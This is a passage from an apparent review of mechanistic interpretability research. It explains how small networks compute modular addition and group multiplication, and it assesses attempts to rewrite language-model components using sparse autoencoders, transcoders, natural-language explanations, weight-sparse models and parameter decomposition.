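The score in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need to divide, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the starting point.

To see the steps with smaller numbers, take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With $k=1$, each unit is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. Step 2 gives

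$$(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) \approx -0.22$$

for the cosine, and 0.97 for the sine. These are the coordinates of the number 2. The table shows the scores for each candidate, with a second frequency added.

| Candidate $c$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
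| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding frequencies matters much more with 113 candidates, where any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

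### Replacing parts of the network with the formulas

Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with what their account predicted. The original loss was $2.4\times10^{-7}$.

| What they replaced | Replacement | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of 433 of the 512 neurons | For each neuron, a quadratic polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency | $2.48\times10^{-7}$ |
| The neurons' activations | Only their components along $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
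| All the logits | A weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five frequencies | $4.7\times10^{-8}$ |

The last and most drastic replacement reduces the whole network to one formula with five fitted weights. The formula generates about 1.4 million logits. The loss fell by about 80%.

That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the original network already gave the right answer a probability of about 0.9999998. For comparison, guessing at random would give a loss of 4.7. The formula kept essentially all of the network's performance. It accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the other 5% was slightly harmful, since the loss fell without it.

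Replacing individual neurons with polynomials is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the polynomials' coefficients are fitted to each neuron's recorded activations. A good fit shows that the products from step 2 are present, but not how ReLU neurons compute them when they can only add and cut off negative values.

The explanation also helped Nanda and colleagues understand grokking. Throughout training, they measured what the network's loss would be with only the five frequencies it ended up using. This loss started to fall well before the network improved on pairs it hadn't seen. The circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, and the sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed what the network had memorised.

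*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator trained to draw the answer to a sum given as pictures. The model encodes the images as periodic features and combines them with the same identities.

### The clock and the pizza

The algorithm above is only one of the ways neural networks do modular addition, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. With ordinary attention, a typical network used the algorithm above, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the network used another algorithm, which they call the pizza.

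The pizza algorithm also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two points. The midpoint lies at the average of the two angles (or directly opposite), so the network has to double its angle to get the sum. Absolute values are enough for this, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. The clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide. The two algorithms give the candidate $c$ different scores:

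$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$
$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock face with $k=1$, it is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.87 for 3 + 5 and 0 for 1 + 7, although all three sums are 8. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so this circle can't be used to tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network makes up for this by using circles at other frequencies as well. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy was only 32.8%.

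When each circle was analyzed separately, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the pizza network's logits, and the pizza formula explained about 99%. Someone who checked only whether the answers were right could have replaced the pizza network with the clock formula without noticing the mistake.

Zhong and colleagues could also control which algorithm emerged by mixing the fixed attention with ordinary attention in varying proportions. The trained networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention rose. In wider networks, the switch happened at a higher share. One very wide transformer learned the pizza algorithm even with only ordinary attention.

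Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract description behind findings that differ widely. Earlier studies reported three to eight frequencies in transformers but every available frequency in simple MLPs. For now, a rewrite that explains one modular addition network has to be checked again before it is taken to explain another.

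### Recurrent networks translated into Python

People had to do most of the work in these cases. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Such a network carries a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from each step to the next:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

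Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights while leaving the outputs essentially unchanged. Next, it converts the hidden states into whole numbers or bits. For example, if the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, they lie on a grid with a spacing of 1.5, so MIPS can number them 1, 2, 4 and 5. That turns $f$ and $g$ into lookup tables, and MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that produce the tables. Finally, it writes the formulas into a short Python program, which replaces the entire network.

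For adding two binary numbers, MIPS recovered the method taught at school. At each position, the program adds the two digits and the carried digit, writes down the last digit of the result and carries a 1 if the total is more than one. Michaud and colleagues then formally verified that the program is correct for binary numbers of any length, a guarantee they could not have got by testing the network.

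MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning it produced a program for each that was right 100% of the time. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so for each of the other 30, a network had an algorithm that the method failed to extract. Those 30 include simple tasks such as finding the smallest or largest number so far.

MIPS sometimes failed because of noise. In one task, a person could read the right formula from the lookup table, but a few wrong entries kept the automatic search from finding it. Other networks, such as those that find the most common number in a list, store information in continuous quantities, which MIPS can't convert into whole numbers.

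Given only examples of inputs and outputs, GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 of the tasks. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, which shows that MIPS wasn't just finding programs that were easy to guess, though we can learn little from the comparison about current language models.

A program can also be hard to read. For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a correct program with starting values such as 198 and 483 and lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them. Both programs perform as well as the network, but a reader would learn almost nothing from the first.

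### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) works in the opposite direction, compiling human-readable code into the weights of a transformer. The correct explanation of the network is therefore known in advance, so if an interpretability method gives a different answer, the method is wrong. With a trained network, the error could instead be in the researchers' own account.

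Lindner and colleagues also suggest a version of the rewrite test in which a researcher replaces parts of a trained model with compiled ones. Because the compiled parts come from source code, a reader can see exactly what explanation they implement.

However, compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones and use their weights less efficiently. A method that works on a compiled network could still fail on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to ever compile a fully featured language model this way.

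### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

Researchers usually test a rewrite on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all inputs. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true one.

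Their networks take four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has a single attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by one, so if the largest number is 40 and the next is 39, the 40 gets roughly three quarters of the attention.

Someone who understood nothing about the network could prove its accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives a perfectly tight bound but a very long proof.

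Partly understanding the network makes the proof much shorter. Because the head's output is a weighted mixture of contributions from the four numbers, Gross and colleagues need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, including the largest and the last. They show that if the network is right on all of these, it is also right on the inputs made up from them. Even shorter proofs assume more of the explanation, for instance that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being attended to.

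The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves unexplained. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the most damaging values possible. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks, whose true accuracy was 99.92%.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
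| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The bound falls because short proofs treat related quantities separately. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 5 and 1 on some inputs, and 1 and 5 on the others. The total is always 6, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part on its own can only guarantee a total of at least 2.

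The two bottom rows rest on the same understanding of the network, but a better way of bounding a sum doubled the guarantee. A low bound can therefore come from loose estimates in the proof as well as from a poor explanation, and a figure of 70.2% doesn't mean that the explanation covers 70.2% of what the network does.

There is still evidence that the score tracks faithfulness. One group of proofs assumes that attention scores follow a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The guarantee tended to be higher for those of the 151 networks where this assumption was closer to the truth, even among proofs of the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that explanations usually need to be causal and mechanistic to give a useful bound, which would make the method good at filtering out explanations that are merely plausible.

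The main obstacle is noise. In these networks, the pattern of attending to larger numbers was about 600 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the attention scores. But those scores are the product of several matrices, each with small irregularities. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became too weak to be useful. The real errors don't combine that way, but there may be no short explanation of why not. This is discouraging because these networks have only one layer, and larger models have many more places for errors to build up.

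### Two explanations of group multiplication

Compact proofs are particularly useful when researchers have more than one explanation to compare, as they did for networks that learn group multiplication, a generalisation of modular addition. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form a group, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the 120. The network takes two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, as input and must output the result, $ab$.

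Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks do this with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Such an assignment is called a representation. On this account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

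$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

the sum of the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues tested this account on a network with one hidden layer by replacing the relevant neurons with the matrix entries it predicts. The loss fell by 70%, from $2.38\times10^{-6}$ to $7.0\times10^{-7}$. Removing the predicted entries for the more important of the network's two representations raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

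This is good evidence that the network produces $\rho(ab)$ and uses it, but weaker evidence that it does so by multiplying matrices. In the main group of neurons, entries of $\rho(ab)$ explained only about 11% of the variation. Entries of $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ explained most of the rest, and about 12% was left unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU layer.

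*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) studied the same kind of network and described it in terms of cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. For instance, the 24 rearrangements that move object 5 to position 2 form a coset. Cosets can give information about the result without matrices. If $b$ moves object 5 to position 2, and $a$ moves whatever is in position 2 to position 4, then the combination moves object 5 to position 4. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer.

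They became confident in this account only after causal experiments on the network. They argue that until such experiments are done, the link between a proposed circuit and its task is only a correlation, and people should treat the mechanism as a theory.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed an account meant to cover both findings and tested it with compact proofs. The account centres on what they call a $\rho$-set, roughly a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only swap among themselves. With five such vectors for the five objects, the rearrangements that take the fifth vector to the second form a coset. Matrices and cosets can therefore both show up in the same weights, so a researcher who looks for either will find it.

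Finding $\rho(ab)$ or a coset inside the network doesn't show which steps the network takes. A proof is a stricter test because it must show from the weights that the network answers correctly, and any step the explanation leaves out makes the proof longer or the guarantee weaker.

More recent work has started to explain why networks learn these structures. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in an idealised version of training, each neuron in a two-layer network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, one that doesn't split into simpler ones. But Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned different representations, and different numbers of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists which representations a network will learn as an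 open problem, and notes that researchers can only find out after training.

### What made these networks tractable

All of these tasks except curve detection have exact answers that a few lines of code can produce. Researchers could test every pair of numbers modulo 113, or every set of four numbers below 64, and measure a replacement's errors exactly. Each network also did a single job, so a part with one role in the explanation was unlikely to have another.

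Training also helped, because weight decay removed most of what the modular addition network had memorised, and MIPS searched for the smallest network that worked. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual effort and their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

It probably helped most that mathematicians had already worked out the relevant theory, but much depends on choosing the right part of it. Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier studies found that these networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the algorithm only looked messier because those studies analysed multiplication with a tool meant for addition.

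The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 5 is $3^5$ and 4 is $3^4$. Multiplying 5 by 4 then means adding the exponents to get 9, and subtracting 6 because the powers repeat every six steps. The result is $3^3$, which is 6 modulo 7, as is 20. When the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies stood out and the neurons fell into clear groups. The weights were just as orderly before, but nobody could see this without the right change of variables. Nobody has a comparable theory for most of what a language model does.

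## Attempts to rewrite parts of language models

Researchers who want to rewrite part of a language model have no theory to supply the formulas, so they usually start by training an auxiliary network to separate a layer's activations into features, and then try to describe the features. Paulo and Belrose came closest to the rewrite test by replacing part of a layer with written descriptions, but the model performed about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero. Replacements produced by further training can preserve more of the performance.

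### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Gao and colleagues give the standard version as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

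Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so apart from a constant, the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of directions. The difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features on every token and be no easier to interpret than the layer itself.

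In the earlier example, three features share two activations, as directions 120 degrees apart. An autoencoder can use those directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with all the constants at zero. When feature 1 is present alone, the layer holds $(1, 0)$. The encoder returns $(1, 0, 0)$ and the decoder rebuilds $(1, 0)$ exactly. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the layer holds $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the encoder returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The right features are active, but the decoder rebuilds only $(0.25, 0.43)$, which is half as long as the original vector.

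The penalty also shrinks feature values. If a feature's true value is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the quantity $(1-z)^2 + 0.2z$ is lowest at $z = 0.9$, so training reduces the value by a tenth. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features without a penalty, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error.

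In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of the features in large autoencoders stopped activating unless the researchers took countermeasures. Low reconstruction error and high sparsity also don't guarantee that features are meaningful. An autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could act as a lookup table, giving every activation vector its own feature and reconstructing it perfectly.

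### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input. It can show what the activations contain at one place in the network, but not how a layer transforms them. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - f(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

Paulo and Belrose used the form

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

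The encoder $W_1$ determines when each feature is active, and the decoder $W_2$ determines what an active feature adds to the residual stream. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ connects the input directly to the output. Adding it made the imitation more accurate without making the features harder to interpret. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) suggests a reason. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of its input, and a direct connection can reproduce that part without using any features. This figure covers attention as well as the MLP, so it applies only loosely to the transcoder result.

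### One layer described in English

Paulo and Belrose replaced the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. This MLP is one of 12 in the model and contains about 3% of its parameters. Their procedure had five steps.

1. They trained a transcoder on 8 billion tokens of text. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at each token.
2. For each feature, they gave a language model passages in which the feature was active. The language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of what the passages had in common.
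3. They gave another language model, Llama 3 8B, the explanation and a new passage, and asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. They used the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave to each.
4. They calibrated these ratings against the feature's real activations and kept the 32 highest.
5. They passed the predicted activations through the transcoder's decoder, put the result into Pythia, and measured the loss on the next token.

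Testing every feature on 10,000 prompts took about 327 million predictions. Pythia's original loss on these prompts was 3.19. Paulo and Belrose compared each altered model with copies of Pythia saved earlier in training.

| What stands in for the MLP layer | Share of training after which Pythia had a similar loss |
|---|---|
| The transcoder | about 25% |
| The transcoder, with all features predicted from explanations | about 10–15% |
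| Zeros | similar to the row above |
| Predictions from explanations, without calibration | almost none |

The explanations therefore contributed very little, since a predictor that ignored them and called every feature inactive would have done only slightly worse. Replacing only some of the features didn't help. When Paulo and Belrose started with the features whose explanations had scored best in separate tests, the result was still close to that of zeroing the same share of the transcoder. Choosing features at random was worse. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer.

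The trained transcoder alone reduced the model's performance to its level about 25% of the way through training, and removing the layer's output altogether reduced it to its level at 10–15%. Even perfect explanations could therefore only have improved the result within that narrow range. Paulo and Belrose rewrote only one layer because they expected that rewriting all of them would make the model unusable.

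A successful rewrite would also have explained only part of the layer, because the written explanations replaced only the encoder. The decoder and the direct connection kept their trained values, and none of the explanations covered what an active feature adds to the residual stream.

### Why the explanations failed

Paulo and Belrose blame low specificity, which is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly labels inactive. The measured specificity was around 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token with 32,768 features. Even a specificity of 99% would produce about 330, ten times the number of active features. Keeping false alarms down to three per token would take a specificity of about 99.99%.

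The calibration in step 4 removes most of these errors, but it can also remove correct predictions. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and Llama gives 200 of the 1,000 tokens a substantial rating. Calibration keeps the order of the ratings but adjusts their sizes to match how often, and how strongly, the feature is really active, so only the top-rated token keeps a positive value. If Llama ranked the right token first, this removes 199 false alarms. If it ranked the right token fifth, calibration deletes the correct prediction and leaves a false one. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found that the predictions had too many false alarms before calibration and missed too many active features after it.

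Overly broad explanations are an old problem. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop", because the explanation covered every case where the feature was active and the method gave little weight to false positives. Anyone who used such an explanation to run the model would also activate the feature everywhere else the word occurs.

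Paulo and Belrose conclude that explanations need much more detail, especially about where a feature is inactive. They suggest showing pairs of very similar features to the model that writes the explanations, so that it has to describe the difference.

Some of the failure may be due to Llama or the calibration rather than the explanations. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated against the real distribution of activations on the test prompts, the rewritten model did better than the one with zeros. They expect a larger calibration sample to have the same effect, but they lacked the resources to generate the predictions. But any calibration uses recorded activations for every feature, which a strict rewrite test would not allow. The result is strong evidence against one-sentence explanations applied by a small language model, but much weaker evidence that no written account could work.

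### Passing activations through text

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a stronger model in place of Llama. A newer paper, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), puts text inside the model in a different way, using two modified copies of a language model. The first copy receives an activation vector and writes a text about it. The second receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction.

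A natural language autoencoder is less of a rewrite than Paulo and Belrose's method, which used one fixed explanation per feature on every prompt. The autoencoder writes a new text for every vector after seeing that vector, so the original model has to do the computation first. At best, the text describes what the model is representing at one moment, but it doesn't give a rule for working out the next activation.

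Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the text is true, either. Anthropic reports that the texts sometimes contain false claims about the prompt, such as phrases that never appeared in it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how much such errors affect reconstruction. Replacing the correct text with the text for a different activation increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between vectors, by 23.86 degrees. Replacing it with a fluent but false version increased the error by only 0.06 degrees. Training for reconstruction therefore penalizes false details of this kind almost not at all.

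The second copy can also rebuild much of the activations from the prompt's own words. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that reads the activations at 12 consecutive tokens and rebuilds the last one. Its reconstructions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the activations. But its texts quoted 11 consecutive tokens of the prompt on average, and a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached 64%. Most of the 80% therefore needn't come from any insight into the model. The researchers don't consider the quoting a major problem at present, because the texts still did well in their other evaluations.

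In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao extended the method from activations to computation, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters and 24 layers. The method takes the difference between the residual stream before the first layer and after the last, describes it in a few bullet points, and rebuilds it from them. When the rebuilt difference replaced the original, the model's most likely next token stayed the same 29.5% of the time, up from 11.9% before the final stage of training.

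Hao checked 100 of the explanations by hand. Only 20 both made a plausible prediction about the next token and correctly identified which tokens the model had made more or less likely. The explanations often identified the kind of continuation, such as a date or a name, but not the specific date or name. Even a perfect explanation of this kind would describe what the 24 layers had changed, but not how they changed it.

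### Trained replacements in larger models

Replacing part of a language model with a sparse autoencoder or transcoder preserves more performance when the feature activations don't have to be predicted from written explanations. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder on GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network, and only 7% of its features had stopped activating. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 still performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

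That is a large penalty for re-expressing the activations at a single point. Gao and colleagues found that bigger language models needed bigger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error, and that their fits improved when they assumed some error would remain at any autoencoder size. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise, that sparse features can't capture efficiently. The autoencoder also didn't explain how GPT-4 produces the activations or uses them, since GPT-4 still did both.

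The cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) cover much more of a model. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. Errors accumulate because each layer works on a residual stream that earlier replacements have already altered.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing amounts back. Suppose an MLP layer adds 5.0 to some direction and the transcoder's features add only 4.2. The researchers run the original model to find the difference, 0.8, and insert it as an error term. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the replacement then reproduces the original exactly on that prompt, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The exact match is therefore no evidence for the explanation. On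 another prompt, the layer might add 3.0 where the features add 3.5, and adding the old correction of 0.8 would increase the error.

The researchers also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. This lets them trace how information from one token affects a feature at another, but not why the head attended to that token, which is most of what needs explaining about an induction head.

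Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the connections between transcoder features are noisy when averaged over all prompts, so clean circuits appear only for individual prompts. Later work explains attention by tracing which features of the query and the key interact, but it hasn't usually produced simple circuits because the computation tends to be spread across several heads.

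Oskin objects to this approach because a trained explainer is a second model, which people have to understand before they can use it to understand the first. Oskin instead lets opposing contributions cancel, then looks for the MLP neurons and attention channels that push a particular prediction up. In the main test model, eight of these components were typically enough to produce the predicted token when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. Eight random components failed on all 115 predictions. However, the model had processed the earlier positions in full, and each set of components applies to only one prediction. Listing the components also doesn't explain what they do, and Oskin found that about three quarters of what drives a typical neuron doesn't correspond to any category of words.

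### Models trained to have few weights

Researchers can train a model that is easier to read instead of trying to explain an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

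They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well when they mean-ablated everything else. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

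The quotation mark circuit has nine connections, and Gao and colleagues account for all of them.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the current position.
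3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two among 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the complete model, not just the circuit, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation therefore predicted behaviour on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit, which is better evidence for it than the circuit's small size.

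The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation mark circuit, and its simplified description leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels. The researchers chose three circuits to read by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They left the trained weights in place, so this was not a rewrite. But a description of nine connections is probably detailed enough for someone to write them from scratch.

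The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't think they will ever match the most capable dense models. To study existing models, they trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the tests covered only one signal per task, not the dense model's whole computation.

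*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models each had their own explanation, a far larger share than in dense models. The study also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so the interpretable share of all weights sounds more impressive than the share of non-zero weights.

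### Splitting weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into pieces that researchers can remove separately. The pieces add up to the original weights, so the decomposition leaves the model unchanged, whereas a transcoder may reach the same outputs by different steps.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three requirements, which it shares with an earlier method by Dan Braun and colleagues. The pieces must sum to the network's weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each piece should be simple. Braun and colleagues' method estimated which pieces mattered most for an input, ran the network with only those, and trained them to give the original output. The pieces were as large as the whole network, which made the method expensive. The 2025 method splits each weight matrix separately into much smaller pieces:

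$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each piece measures how much of its input lies along one direction, $v_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is on each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The altered matrix is then

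$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, but one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed, and the model's predictions should hardly change.

They should also hold for every combination of such removals. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing either one alone changes the score by 3, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so both would seem irrelevant in a test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together. Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues tested random ones and also used an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

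The requirement also rules out the trivial answer of inventing a separate piece for every training example that only produces the right output for that example. Each piece would pass if all the others were always removed, but when even a few others remain, their effects interfere.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices in the attention and MLP layers, which hold about 42% of the model's parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were needed per token. How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on which ones are kept.

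| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the last three rows compare well with the 10% for GPT-4, where the autoencoder altered only one layer. They caution that such comparisons assume both models used their training compute about equally well. The most damaging combinations are still a weakness. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for such a combination, and 25 after 160 steps.

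The pieces often have a recognisable role. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", the model assigns the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two pieces from the MLP layers lowers this to 0.046. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a set of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket when they remove all the others. The prediction fails completely when an optimiser selects which of the other pieces to leave in, so the 14 pieces are a badly incomplete account of how the model predicts the bracket.

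Bushnaq and colleagues then edited by hand a piece of the model that responds to the signal for the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They replaced its output direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o", and the model then predicted surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects, and they acknowledge that they picked a task with unusually few relevant pieces. Still, they chose the new direction based on an understanding of what the piece responds to and how the output layer scores "o".

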